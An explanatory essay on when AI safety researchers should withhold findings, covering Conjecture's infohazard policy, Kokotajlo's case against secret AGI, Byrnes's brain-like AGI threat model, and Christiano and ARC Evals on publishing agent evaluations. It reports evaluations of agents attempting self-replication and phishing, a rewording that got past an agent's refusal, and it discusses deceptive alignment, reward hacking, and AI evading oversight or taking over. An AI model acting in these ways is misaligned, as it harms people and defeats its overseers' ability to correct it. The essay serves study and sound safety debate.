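These last two are attention hazards. Researchers publish many proposals for faster training, and most of them probably achieve little. If a competent company picks one, its competitors learn which paper is worth their time.

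All five examples concern faster training. A theory of how the brain produces motivation, or a better way to give a language model long-term memory, would fall under a broader rule that projects should start secret if they could "conceivably" advance capabilities. But Conjecture also told staff they could discuss an idea freely if it helped alignment and was unlikely to improve capabilities. Many alignment ideas fit both descriptions, so staff would often have to ask.

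One reader complained that Conjecture had described a process but not the criteria researchers needed to tell whether a particular idea is dangerous and why. The reader wondered whether the company had such criteria and was keeping them secret.

In her September 2020 post *Needed: AI infohazard policy*, alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked others in the field to agree on criteria for deciding which results to publish, whom to ask for advice, and what to do with results they held back. She wrote that organisations might already have their own rules, but as far as she knew they did not share or coordinate them, and policies that were sensible separately could work badly together.

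Kosoy expected researchers to publish most results while AGI was still distant, because no single group was likely to reach safe AGI alone. The incentive for secrecy would grow when AGI was near and one group might be able to complete the remaining work alone. Soares saw less reason to withhold results when AGI is near, but he was writing about basic theory, which would then have no time to influence other people's work.

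The discussion of Kosoy's post produced a rough scale for judging how dangerous an idea is. It has three parts:

- how far the idea goes towards supplying something that powerful AI still lacks, from clearly insufficient to plausibly a full solution;
- how usable it is, from an abstract idea to a practical method;
- how original it is, from a synthesis of familiar ideas to something completely unexpected.

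A remark that agents need better memory would score low on all three. A working design for a motivation system, taken from neuroscience and new to AI researchers, could score high on all of them. But to use the scale, researchers need a list of what powerful AI still lacks, and that list could be hazardous. If they keep it secret, they can't easily debate it or share it with the people who are supposed to follow it.

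Another participant suggested comparing how much a result helps alignment with how much it helps capabilities. Suppose research produces, on average, one unit of alignment progress for every ten of capability progress, a ratio of 0.1. A result with a ratio of 0.11 is then worth publishing. Someone replied that the average should include the researcher's own future work. If that work is good enough to raise the average to 0.12, publishing the 0.11 result makes things slightly worse. Nobody can measure these units, so researchers can't use the rule to decide real cases, but it explains why a result that helps alignment may still be better unpublished.

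### Choosing the audience

Researchers can also publish an idea without promoting it. One participant in the 2020 discussion observed that many AI papers get only a handful of citations, so an unadvertised paper may reach only a few interested people. The participant also suggested publishing under a pseudonym. Someone replied that software might one day identify authors by their writing style, which would draw attention to the papers they had wanted to keep obscure.

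Researchers can share a warning with only the people who can act on it. Some people who think about biological risks prefer this approach because the relevant scientists and officials are few and easy to identify, so telling everyone else adds danger but little benefit. This is harder with capability insights because the people best placed to make a new design safe often work for companies that would also like to build it.

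*Consider keeping your threat models private* raises another reason to avoid public forums: AI models may later train on whatever people post there. The post considers sending new threat models privately to the groups best placed to respond. But researchers outside the major organisations would then know less about the risks those organisations take most seriously, and everyone would lose the corrections and additions that come from open discussion.

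Restricted sharing depends on recipients keeping an idea to themselves even if they think it harmless. In December 2023 Thane Ruthenis proposed a norm that alignment researchers should not pass on an idea they hear from another researcher who considers it an exfohazard, even if that researcher's view of AI risk seems absurd to them. They may still discuss the idea if they already knew it or later work it out for themselves.

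Ruthenis argues from the fact that alignment researchers disagree widely. The most accurate model of AI risk probably looks unconvincing to almost everyone who doesn't hold it. If people feel free to repeat whatever seems harmless to them, either the dangerous ideas will leak or researchers will talk only to those who already agree with them. A person who follows the norm is mostly safe to confide in, because hearing a secret does not make them more likely to spread it.

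The norm gives worried researchers less power than its title suggests. Ruthenis said that only the person who shared an idea can restrict it, in reply to a reader who thought the norm would let Bob stop people from discussing Alice's research and called that a terrible policy. Another reader suggested a time limit. If you would have discovered the idea on your own in a week, you should have to keep it secret for only a week. That seems fair, but people are bad at judging what they would have discovered. Ruthenis also admitted that knowing a secret could influence someone's research until they reached the same idea and wrongly believed they had found it independently.

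### Safety secrets and trade secrets

Anthropic has said that it considers no area of research automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and it has a formal review for difficult cases. Unlike Conjecture, it described this procedure only in outline.

Outsiders would find it hard to judge a company's decision to withhold information, even if the company let an independent evaluator see its internal data. For example, the evaluator might report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and the company might remove the most informative evidence before publication because that evidence could help other developers.

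This would be a form of staged disclosure, in which the evaluator sees the evidence and the public gets only the conclusion. Readers might learn something they couldn't work out from the company's products, but they would have to trust the evaluator's reading of the evidence. Because the other developers are also its competitors, the company has reason to hide a method that speeds up AI research whether it fears dangerous AI or only wants to stay ahead, so readers could infer little about its motive from the redactions.

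Secrecy rules don't reveal much about motive either. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* compares Conjecture's system to the way hedge funds and classified research projects divide up information. Cases where safety and profit favour different decisions are more useful. Evidence that a model behaves badly may embarrass its maker without helping anyone build a better one, so a company that withholds only for safety should be willing to publish it. It should also be reluctant to demonstrate a new capability if rivals would learn what is possible, even when the demonstration would attract customers. If a company instead hides its failures and advertises its breakthroughs, commercial motives better explain its behaviour.

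A company's redactions are worth checking because AI companies often control how information about their risks is produced and shared, and may have incentives to prevent, conceal or distort it, as Ezell and Bucknall point out in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (2025). They draw on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries, where companies had similar control. An outside evaluator can help if it has read the full text and is free to say publicly whether the redacted material would help a rival build AI faster.

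Deadlines would help too, because secrecy can continue after the reason for it has gone. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness* describes how an organisation may have early successes in secret, use them to justify continued secrecy, and then decline without anyone noticing. The organisation keeps its good reputation because outsiders hear about the successes and not the recent failures. The post therefore recommends secrecy only as a rare, short-term measure. A company withholding a capability insight could set a date on which it must either release the insight or give an independent reviewer a new reason for withholding it.

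### The argument against building AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, who commented on drafts of Conjecture's policy, later argued in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that secrecy about AGI itself would be dangerous. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guesses that companies have usually announced a new frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expects company leaders to wait longer with AGI because they will fear public anger, faster competition and government intervention. Meanwhile, he expects them to use the system to automate their own research and build stronger systems.

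Only a few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks such a group would most likely end up with a misaligned system it believed was aligned. He distinguishes ordinary alignment failures from those that lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing the problem. Once a system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access, even one failure of the second kind could be catastrophic, and he expects hurried development to produce several.

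If the system turned out to be aligned, the same small group would have enormous power. They could use it to take over the government, or just to avoid a trial for the risks they had taken. Kokotajlo once thought the best protection was for good people to reach AGI first. He now expects that even good people would be tempted to abuse their position.

He had also opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race between developers. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. He points to the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He thinks secrecy may similarly keep the American public ignorant of AGI while the Chinese government learns about it through spies.

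Kokotajlo thinks terrorists should not get a model's weights, the internal numbers that make it work. But he wants the public to know what the strongest systems can do, and scientists to be able to study them. He suggests that once a company's models reach a certain score on agreed tests, it should have to publish its best internal results. It should also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally, and publish its argument that those models are safe. Employees should be free to criticise that argument in public without asking permission.

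These proposals allow secrecy about how a system works, but they conflict with Conjecture's wish to hide even its interest in a published technique. One critic thought they would greatly help other American companies, which probably spy on each other less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Test results and employees' accounts could point competitors towards the right research and persuade investors to fund it. Outside access would also let competitors train their own models on the secret model's outputs.

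One reply to this objection was that people in the industry and their investors already know roughly what is happening, while the public can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it. On this view, publishing test results would inform the public more than it would help competitors. The critic agreed that transparency would probably increase spending on safety, but saw a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would reduce it.

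## How Steven Byrnes writes about brain-like AGI

Rules for restricted sharing work best when a researcher can separate the parts of an idea that help people prepare for dangerous AI from the parts that help people build it. These are hard to separate in Steven Byrnes's subject, brain-like AGI. Byrnes trained as a physicist and now studies AGI safety as a research fellow at Astera, which also funds brain-inspired AI. He expects somebody to build AGI eventually by copying or reinventing the way the human brain learns. He has published a long account of how such a system would work and why it would be dangerous, but he hopes nobody will discover its most powerful component until people know how to make it safe.

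In the talk *EAI Alignment Speaker Series #1*, Byrnes said that researchers should have contingency plans for any plausible path to AGI, and that "a doomer like me" might call such a path a threat model. His own threat model has stayed much the same since he began blogging about AGI safety as a hobby in 2019. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he says that human intelligence comes mainly from one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm, centred on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He says this algorithm differs from language models and is more powerful, and that nobody knows how it works. According to Byrnes, someone will someday reverse-engineer it or invent something similar, and the result will be AGI, then superintelligence.

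All five steps are about how people get to AGI, so they are a development model in Rohin Shah's terms. Byrnes needs them before he can explain what would go wrong.

### A learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

Byrnes set out the details in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of fifteen posts first published in 2022. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) announces his latest revision. In the series, he divides the brain into two subsystems.

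The learning subsystem includes the cortex and several other structures, such as the cerebellum. Byrnes argues that it "learns from scratch", much like a neural network whose internal numbers start out random. Evolution supplied the method of learning, but the contents come from experience. This is a stronger claim than saying the brain changes over time. A video game also changes as it tracks a player's health and inventory, but it does not learn how the world works.

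Scientists disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. Some neuroscientists who model the brain as a network of simple units, such as Randall O'Reilly, think it does, while evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker think evolution built specialised abilities into it.

The steering subsystem consists of the hypothalamus, a small structure deep in the brain, and the brainstem. It contains innate drives, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Byrnes thinks that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from these drives. In support, he notes that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting. He also gives the example of MuZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned to play games by planning towards a reward. If programmers set its reward to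 zero for everything, it would act randomly forever and would not develop a sense of justice by itself.

*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk essay that presents the model to a wider audience, explains that the learning subsystem could learn almost anything and that the steering subsystem determines what it sets out to learn.

### How the two subsystems work together

In the series, the two subsystems together carry out a kind of model-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning means trying things and adjusting behaviour to get more reward. A model-based system also learns how the world works, so it can predict the results of an action before taking it. Byrnes's version is also "actor-critic", meaning that an actor comes up with things to do and a critic predicts how much reward each would bring.

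Suppose a child finds a biscuit tin. The cortex acts as the actor and produces the idea of opening it. The critic predicts a reward of 2. The child eats a biscuit, circuits in the brainstem detect sugar, and the actual reward is 10. The critic's prediction then changes by a simple rule:

new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × (actual reward − old prediction)

With a learning rate of one quarter, the prediction rises from 2 to 4, and a second biscuit raises it to 5.5. (Fuller versions of the rule also count later rewards.) Soon the child finds the thought of the tin attractive, even though the brainstem has no innate circuit for recognising tins. In Byrnes's model the actor proposes thoughts and plans as well as movements, so the same process can lead to a plan to reach the kitchen unnoticed.

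The example works because sugar is easy to detect. One reader of the series compared the example with a reward for increasing human flourishing. A simple circuit can detect sugar on the tongue, but flourishing is a concept somewhere in the learned world model, which has no labels. The steering subsystem therefore has no direct way to find the concept and attach a reward to it.

### Why the warning includes the architecture

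Byrnes expects the source code of a brain-like AGI to have a "reward function slot", where programmers can put whatever code they like. With the wrong code in the slot, the AGI would be indifferent to whether people live or die, and nobody knows what the right code is.

Byrnes needs the neuroscience to support the warning that a brain-like AGI might not care about people. Most people care about others, so a sceptic could reasonably expect an artificial brain to do the same. To answer, Byrnes has to explain that human kindness depends on particular innate drives, and that an engineer could copy the brain's learning algorithm without them.

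The sceptic might then point out that language models already follow instructions sensibly. If a user asks one to remove the memory leaks from a file, it usually doesn't delete the whole file, although that would technically remove them. Byrnes answers that language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text, and pick up a lot of human common sense that way. A brain-like AGI would not learn this way. But he also thinks imitation keeps language models from figuring out much that people don't already know.

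This last point is a capability insight. If Byrnes is right, the same feature makes language models fairly safe and limits what they can do, so a company that wanted a more powerful system would know which feature to replace. Byrnes could not easily leave this insight out of his warning, because without it readers would not understand why companies might abandon a method that works reasonably well.

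His account of power-seeking raises a similar difficulty. Systems with very different goals may all seek power and resources, because these help with almost any goal. Byrnes says this happens when a system has preferences about the state of the world weeks or months ahead. He expects that an AGI built without such preferences, to prevent power-seeking, would achieve little and that a less careful company's AGI would outcompete it. Safety researchers can learn from this argument why an attractive solution may fail, but builders can also learn from it what sort of preferences a useful AGI needs.

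Much of this architecture was public anyway. In 2022, the AI researcher Yann LeCun published a proposal for an AI system with a learned model of the world, a fixed source of costs (rewards with the sign reversed) and a critic that predicts those costs. Byrnes responded with a post arguing that the design had an unsolved alignment problem. Criticising a published design draws some attention to it but reveals much less than inventing a new design to criticise.

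On the five-level scale from outcomes to code, Byrnes's warning about indifference is detailed down to the level of architecture. A reader can understand why an empty reward slot is dangerous without knowing the algorithm by which the cortex learns or how to build a learner that uses it.

### A small group with a gaming computer

The missing algorithm matters so much because Byrnes expects AGI to arrive through its discovery. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that a small group could discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. AI safety researchers have long used "foom" to mean a sudden jump from unimpressive AI to superintelligence.

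Byrnes concludes, mainly from evidence about the cortex, that a powerful learning algorithm remains to be discovered. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and the instructions for building it have to fit in the human genome. Not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet the human brain invented farming, science and rockets. Researchers have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but nobody has turned one into a program with comparable abilities.

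He expects the algorithm to need very little computing power. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of that year could run an already trained, human-level AGI at human speed. By 2025 he guessed that something like one consumer graphics card would be enough for training as well.

*Foom & Doom 1* also puts the computation needed for training at a thousandth of what companies were using for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². One commenter on the post estimated that 3 × 10²³ calculations, perhaps the amount a human brain does in a lifetime, cost roughly $200,000 in 2025. At that price, training Byrnes's AGI would cost about $13,000. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips to save time, which is still cheap and very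 hard for a government to track.

Byrnes also thinks that once the new kind of AI did anything impressive, little work would remain before superintelligence. He guesses that this work would require between 0 and 30 person-years of research and take at most about two years. *AI 2027*, which assumes that language models lead to superintelligence, forecasts millions of person-years of research over the same stretch. Part of the difference comes from what Byrnes calls a "neuroscience overhang". Scientists have published something like 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. He expects that once people understand the main algorithm, they could quickly use these papers to copy whatever tricks they were still missing.

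If all this is right, tens of thousands of people or organisations could train a superintelligence once they knew the algorithm, and governments could not stop them by monitoring large data centres. Byrnes also does not expect governments to regulate research towards the algorithm, which is mostly done by people who experiment with small models and post the results online. Keeping the algorithm secret might then be the only way left to gain time.

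Byrnes does not think secrecy would gain much. He can imagine one group that is far ahead, keeps its algorithms very secret and uses its lead for careful testing. He thinks this would slow things down by months at best, and he doesn't expect anyone to do it. Secrecy would also rule out public assessments of the risk and most outside work on alignment. But if the secret got out, he thinks development would speed up so much that nobody would have time for either.

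Byrnes's solution is to do the safety work early, while brain-like AI still looks irrelevant. This gives him a strong reason to publish. By his account, a researcher who waited for clear evidence that the threat model was correct would have two years or less to find collaborators and solve the problem with them.

### What Byrnes says about the order of research

Byrnes "desperately" hopes that researchers trying to reverse-engineer the cortex keep failing, at least until there is a much better plan for making brain-like AGI safe. He also says that inventing the next kind of AI is part of the problem, and criticises researchers who describe that work in safety terms such as "controllability" and "robustness". *Foom & Doom 1*, where he makes these points, gives no rule for what he himself will or won't publish.

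His fullest argument about which part of the brain to study concerns connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) asked which areas of science people should speed up if they want the arrival of superhuman AGI to go well. After weighing several considerations, he hoped the cortex would be reverse-engineered "later rather than sooner", but he still favoured connectomics. According to a reviewer's summary of the post, this was because the maps should help people understand the brain's reward and motivation system more than its learning algorithms.

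The anatomy makes this plausible. The cortex is made up of many similar units, and in Byrnes's model, experience determines much of its detailed wiring. A map of one adult's cortex would therefore show a lot of what that person had learned, mixed with the structure that makes learning possible. The hypothalamus and brainstem do many separate innate jobs, so it helps to know which cells connect to which. Recent brain cell atlases also show the greatest variety of cell types in these deep structures, even though the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons.

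The argument for studying the steering side first is that anyone who can build a powerful learner will need something to put in its reward slot. If somebody worked out the cortex tomorrow, many groups could build such a learner, and they would probably choose whatever reward was easy to measure. If scientists had already worked out how compassion arises in people, those groups would have at least one reasonable candidate.

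Others have accepted part of this argument. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes most work on emulating a brain in a computer. People have long worried that anyone attempting this would learn how the brain works and be able to build AGI before finishing the emulation. But the post, citing Byrnes, accepts that connectomics may be beneficial if researchers don't use it to reverse-engineer the learning algorithm.

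Byrnes's research has mostly followed the order he recommends. *My AGI safety research* reports big progress in 2024 on how innate drives like compassion and norm-following might work. In 2025 he tried to apply this directly to alignment, which he found much harder. In the latest version of his series, he treats reward function design as a priority for the field.

Readers have sometimes assumed that Byrnes holds back ideas about the cortex. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who was unconvinced by *Foom & Doom 1*, wrote that it would be fair enough if Byrnes could not argue for his views because the arguments were dangerous. Another reader, who had worked in a lab that modelled the cortex in detail, chose not to ask for his reasoning because of the same concern. Byrnes leaves several claims in the post undefended, but he doesn't give danger as the reason. He says we will soon find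 out whether language models can reach superintelligence, and he refers readers to his earlier post for the hardware estimate.

The claims that a small group could discover brain-like AGI and that it would need very little computing power are among the most alarming parts of Byrnes's threat model, and one commenter complained that such claims rested only on his intuition. If readers assume that better arguments exist in private, they may trust the claims more than the published reasons justify and stop asking questions that Byrnes might be able to answer safely.

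### Can he explain one side without advancing the other?

Some of the steering side also matters for capabilities. In *Two subsystems*, the third post of the series, Byrnes says that people would need to reverse-engineer both subsystems sufficiently well to get brain-like AGI. He also recognises that general intelligence requires some innate drives, such as curiosity, since a learner that never explores will not learn much. One reader suggested that curiosity might instead come from how the cortex and nearby structures are organised, so it isn't certain which subsystem it belongs to.

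*Foom & Doom 1* gives another reason to doubt a clean separation. One way it lists to make an AGI more capable than a human is to give it better motivation, such as more interest in ideas and in getting things done and less in status and gossip. By Byrnes's account, somebody who knew how to design innate drives could therefore use them to make an AGI more capable.

It therefore makes more sense to base publishing decisions on what each drive in the steering side does. An explanation of compassion would help mainly with alignment, because an AGI could presumably learn physics and run a company without compassion. An explanation of curiosity would help anyone trying to get a brain-like system to learn at all. Many drives are probably in between. For example, if Byrnes worked out how the brain recognises that another person is present, his explanation might help engineers build a compassionate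 AI or one that manipulates people.

Publishing about the steering side could also shorten the time available after somebody discovers how the cortex learns. If both sides are necessary, each advance on the steering side leaves less work to do after that discovery. A clear synthesis would be easier for builders to use than the papers it draws on, which would add to the neuroscience overhang that Byrnes warns about. But the synthesis might also lead them to a safer design. In Byrnes's scenario only a few months or years would remain anyway, so a good reward function is probably worth more than a slightly longer wait without one.

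Byrnes thinks the parts of the brain other than the cortex pose little capability risk, because AI companies already know about them. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, he mentioned feedback loops and several kinds of learning that brains and existing AI systems share. He called the cortex the "secret sauce" and wrote that everything else is either irrelevant to language models or already familiar to the people building them. His case for publishing on the steering side depends heavily on that claim.

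### If the cortex is like a transformer

Some critics think there is little left to discover about the cortex. A commenter who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, thought the cortex does roughly the same thing as a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Both build a large predictive model of the world. The commenter thought that language models mainly lack an equivalent of the structures below the cortex, and that AGI will probably be a language model with some extra parts.

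Another critic cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning has already uncovered many of the secrets of the cortex. The critic also noted that several different network designs perform about as well as transformers, which suggests that scale matters more than design. Someone replied that these designs might all share a weakness the brain doesn't have.

If the cortex works much like a transformer, keeping quiet about it protects almost nothing, because companies already have the important part, the learning algorithm. They would still lack the steering side, which is Byrnes's favourite subject. Publishing on that would then be more hazardous than publishing on the cortex, because a company could try giving a language model curiosity or longer-term motivation without waiting for a new learning algorithm.

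Byrnes's safety argument would also have to change, since a system built around a language model would keep at least some of what it learned by imitating people. For a researcher who is unsure which view is right, explanations of compassion are a better choice than explanations of curiosity, because on either view they are useful for alignment and builders have little need for them.

### If there is no simple algorithm

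Other critics doubt that anyone will suddenly discover a simple and far more powerful algorithm. They often argue that such an algorithm would be worth so much money that somebody would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that late discoveries like this are rare, but gives wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as examples. He also compares the algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. When he wrote, mathematicians had been trying to prove it for more than 150 years, and there was a $1 million prize for doing so. He thinks a proof can take that much work to find and still look simple in hindsight.

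One commenter argued that because natural selection works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of separate innovations, perhaps 20 of them, all hard to work out. Another answered that engineers may copy the parts in a different order. People developed the steam engine gradually, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that it does nothing until the last piece is in place. Byrnes makes a similar reply. He agrees that brain-like AI will work badly before it works well, but thinks it will do nothing that language models can't until it is almost finished.

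Greenblatt expects the parts to be useful much earlier. He points out that one could explain the core of modern language models in about 30 pages, yet getting them to their present level took years. He thinks companies would combine early versions of a brain-like method with language models and run them on large computer clusters. He expects this to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 high-end data-centre chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, ahead of every larger group. That event is much narrower than the one Byrnes predicts, which could take two years.

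Byrnes and Greenblatt also read the history of game-playing AI differently. Byrnes compares brain-like AGI to AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself. In his view, most of the work went into reaching the level of a skilled human, and going far beyond that level took little more. Greenblatt estimates that going far beyond it took 30 to 300 times as much compute, and notes that Go and chess programs in general took many years to progress through the range of human skill.

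Their disagreement affects which ideas are safe to publish. If Byrnes is right, a fragment of the cortical algorithm is of little use until somebody has nearly all the others, and then the last fragment is extremely dangerous. A researcher could discuss early fragments fairly safely but would not know which one would be last. If Greenblatt is right, a company could profit from a fragment immediately by adding it to a language model. Each leak would then do a little harm soon, but no single leak would decide the outcome, and the public would have more warning.

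A more radical view is that neuroscience has little left to offer AI. Gwern writes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that deep learning has begun to look like the final kind of AI. A commenter on *AI researchers announce NeuroAI agenda* said insights from neuroscience had been steadily losing importance, although another thought much sharper brain scans could reverse this. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* criticises the argument that much better algorithms must exist because a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours while self-driving cars need billions of miles of data. Byrnes replied that his point was that nobody has built AGI yet. He said he had never relied on the driving comparison, which he considers unfair because the teenager also has years of other experience.

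If these critics are right, publishing on the brain is nearly harmless, but most of the safety work would be preparation for a system that nobody will build.

AI itself might also find the algorithm. In 2025 Byrnes expected language models to help with the search only as ordinary research tools, like programming software and Google. He also said he might not care much if language models did discover the new method, because he wanted to discuss the more dangerous world that would follow. But it matters for secrecy, because if AI agents can read the 100,000 neuroscience papers and test thousands of theories of the cortex, a human researcher who keeps the right theory secret may delay its discovery only briefly. That researcher then has more reason to spend the time helping others prepare.

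## The case for open discussion of language-model agents

Nobody has built the brain-like AGI that Byrnes writes about, but language-model agents already existed in early 2023, when hobbyists began connecting GPT-4 to web browsers and command lines. Safety researchers who tested such agents had to decide how much to publish about them. Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center at the time, wanted them to publish more. The center's evaluations team, ARC Evals (now METR), tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could act dangerously on their own. In July 2023, Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that sharing information about what language models and agents can do makes powerful AI less risky, even if it also attracts more investment.

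He wanted evaluators to share their test tasks, their results and frank accounts of what agents do well and badly. He also thought they could share small improvements in agent design that were hard to separate from the results. He wrote at the request of ARC Evals but spoke only for himself. He had helped to start the team because he already believed its work was valuable, and he more or less acknowledged that this kept him from being a neutral judge.

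### Why Christiano thought agents were fairly safe

A typical agent in 2023 was a language model inside a fairly simple program, known as scaffolding. The program gave the model a goal and a list of tools. The model wrote out its reasoning about what to do next and chose an action. The program carried out the action, added the result to the model's input, and prompted the model again.

Christiano liked this design because people can read and understand every step. He gave the example of Auto-GPT, a popular open-source agent. He thought it pursued a goal by taking steps that a person would rate highly, and that even 2023 models would avoid a sub-plan that people would find unacceptable. Such an agent does not need a measurable target, so there is less danger of reward hacking, where a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

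Good scaffolding also lets a weaker model do the same job. Christiano worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and thought it more likely in complex models trained as a single unit. If a weaker model with good scaffolding could help with alignment research, or persuade governments to act, people would get those benefits with less risk.

He still advised safety researchers not to improve agents on purpose, because AI companies were already looking for the same improvements and better agents would attract money to AI in general. He claimed that if publishing an evaluation happened to speed up agents a little, this would do less harm than speeding up most other kinds of AI.

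### The overhang sum

Christiano's second argument is about overhang, meaning untapped improvement that becomes available quickly once someone invests in it. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they were spending only millions on agents, and agents turned out to matter a lot, a small extra investment could later produce a sudden jump in what AI could do. Making some of the easy improvements early would leave fewer for later.

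He guessed that bringing AI progress forward by one day in 2023, through better agents, would slow it by half a day later on. He also guessed that a day of preparation is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers can then study real failures in systems close to the ones they fear. The net effect, measured in 2023 days, is:

−1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0

The lost day and the recovered half-day cancel out. Christiano was sympathetic to estimates of the amount recovered ranging from 0 to 0.9 days. He also thought that, for government policy, the value of a day had more than doubled in a few years and would double several more times, so the last column of the table uses a value of four.

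| Days recovered later | Net effect if a later day is worth 2 | Net effect if a later day is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Acceleration that loses one day now breaks even when the days recovered later are worth as much as the day lost. If a later day is worth twice as much as a day now, Christiano's argument requires recovering at least half a day, and if it is worth four times as much, a quarter of a day is enough.

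The answer depends heavily on two numbers that nobody has measured. The first could even be negative if, as some people think, a faster start leads to more investment and still faster progress. If each day gained in 2023 led to the loss of another 0.2 days later, the net effect would be −1.4 instead of zero. Christiano thought that both theory and the previous ten years of AI supported the opposite view, but he admitted that settling the matter would take a longer argument.

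He also pointed out that the days recovered must average zero across all forms of progress, because speeding everything up by a day brings AGI one day closer. The number should be above zero for fields with little investment, since they can expand easily later, and well below zero for better computer chips. The case for agents therefore depended on agents being neglected, and would weaken as companies began to spend heavily on them.

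Christiano thought an overhang would be especially dangerous if existing models could already transform the world with the right scaffolding. People would then urgently need to notice this and stop building larger models. Soares recommended almost the opposite for foundational theory, where he thought it safest to wait until the consequences were clearer. Christiano feared that by the time the consequences of better agents were clear, someone would already be able to exploit them all at once.

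### Who would learn from publication

Christiano's case for publishing evaluations does not depend on either of these arguments, because he thought public understanding of AI was valuable in itself. A company that underestimates its own model will spend too little on protecting it from theft. It may also assume that the model cannot tell a test from real use, and trust a safety check that the model could defeat. Governments tend to react to demonstrated dangers. Christiano thought that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent", and his "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. If sharing cut the risk by 20%, for example, acceleration would add back only 2 to 4 points.

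He gave several reasons for expecting the cost to be small:

- People who build language models use them every day and already have a good sense of what they can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders.
- The most enthusiastic developers were already pushing so hard that they were running short of chips and trained staff, and extra enthusiasm would achieve less.
- Recent progress had come mainly from larger and more efficient models, which did not depend on a detailed picture of their weaknesses.
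- General ideas for agents tend to occur to several people at once, as had happened with chain of thought, the practice of having a model reason in writing before it answers.

The first reason is the most important but also the easiest to question, because a convincing demonstration may impress investors as well as officials. Christiano replied that policy is more sensitive than investment to clear evidence and consensus. That was plausible in 2023, when investors were already excited about AI and governments had done little, but it may not hold at other times.

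One commenter preferred to start by asking what people would try anyway. Somebody had already set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. If others are certain to do the same with each new model, an evaluator who carefully tries it before release adds hardly any danger, but one who builds a better version than any user would have tried might add a good deal. This test is simpler than Christiano's estimates, though it requires forecasting what other people will do, which the commenter admitted nobody can do reliably.

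### What ARC Evals still held back

On 1 August 2023, ARC Evals published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, in which Kinniment, Sato and colleagues tested how close agents were to making money, buying computing power and copying themselves without help. They built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them twelve tasks, including setting up a Bitcoin wallet and stealing a password by email from a student who had agreed to take part. The agents managed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing test, one agent researched a different person with the same name as the student.

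The report explained how the agents worked and gave two examples of small fixes. In one, the team added a sentence telling GPT-4 to print the results of its code, which it often failed to do. But ARC Evals withheld the agents' code, complete transcripts of what they did, and its more detailed accounts of their strengths and weaknesses. Christiano wanted evaluators to share these kinds of information.

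ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* explains the decision. The team's best guess was that a fuller report would have reduced risk and that most of the relevant people would have approved of it. But some reviewers of the draft had significant concerns, and there had been little public debate. The creator of Auto-GPT had also told the team that an earlier description of its tests inspired him. ARC Evals therefore chose to be cautious for the time being, but offered to share more with safety evaluators, AI companies and policymakers.

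ARC Evals' approach was stricter than the imaginary majority vote that Bostrom and colleagues suggested, because the team expected to win such a vote but still gave way to the minority. It also appointed outside advisers, who could not overrule the team but could criticise it in public. ARC Evals' *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* explains that publishing its full methods could make it easier to build harmful capabilities.

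Withholding the code doesn't seem to have delayed anyone for long. About a month later, the programmer Thomas Broadley described in *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* how he had written a similar agent and run it on his laptop. After he spent two or three hours improving its instructions, it completed every task that ARC Evals' agents had completed, and also set up a Bitcoin wallet. He did change the wording of one task that the agent refused to do, and he skipped the three tasks he thought it was sure to fail. He had also read ARC Evals' description of its agents, so his success is stronger evidence about the withheld code than about whatever was in the detailed accounts.

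Broadley then hesitated to release his own code because it might advance language-model agents, although he thought any programmer could easily reproduce it. One reader advised him to publish the tests and keep the agent private, another agreed with Christiano that he should publish everything, and a third warned him about the unilateralist's curse. Broadley later released the agent as part of a METR toolkit.

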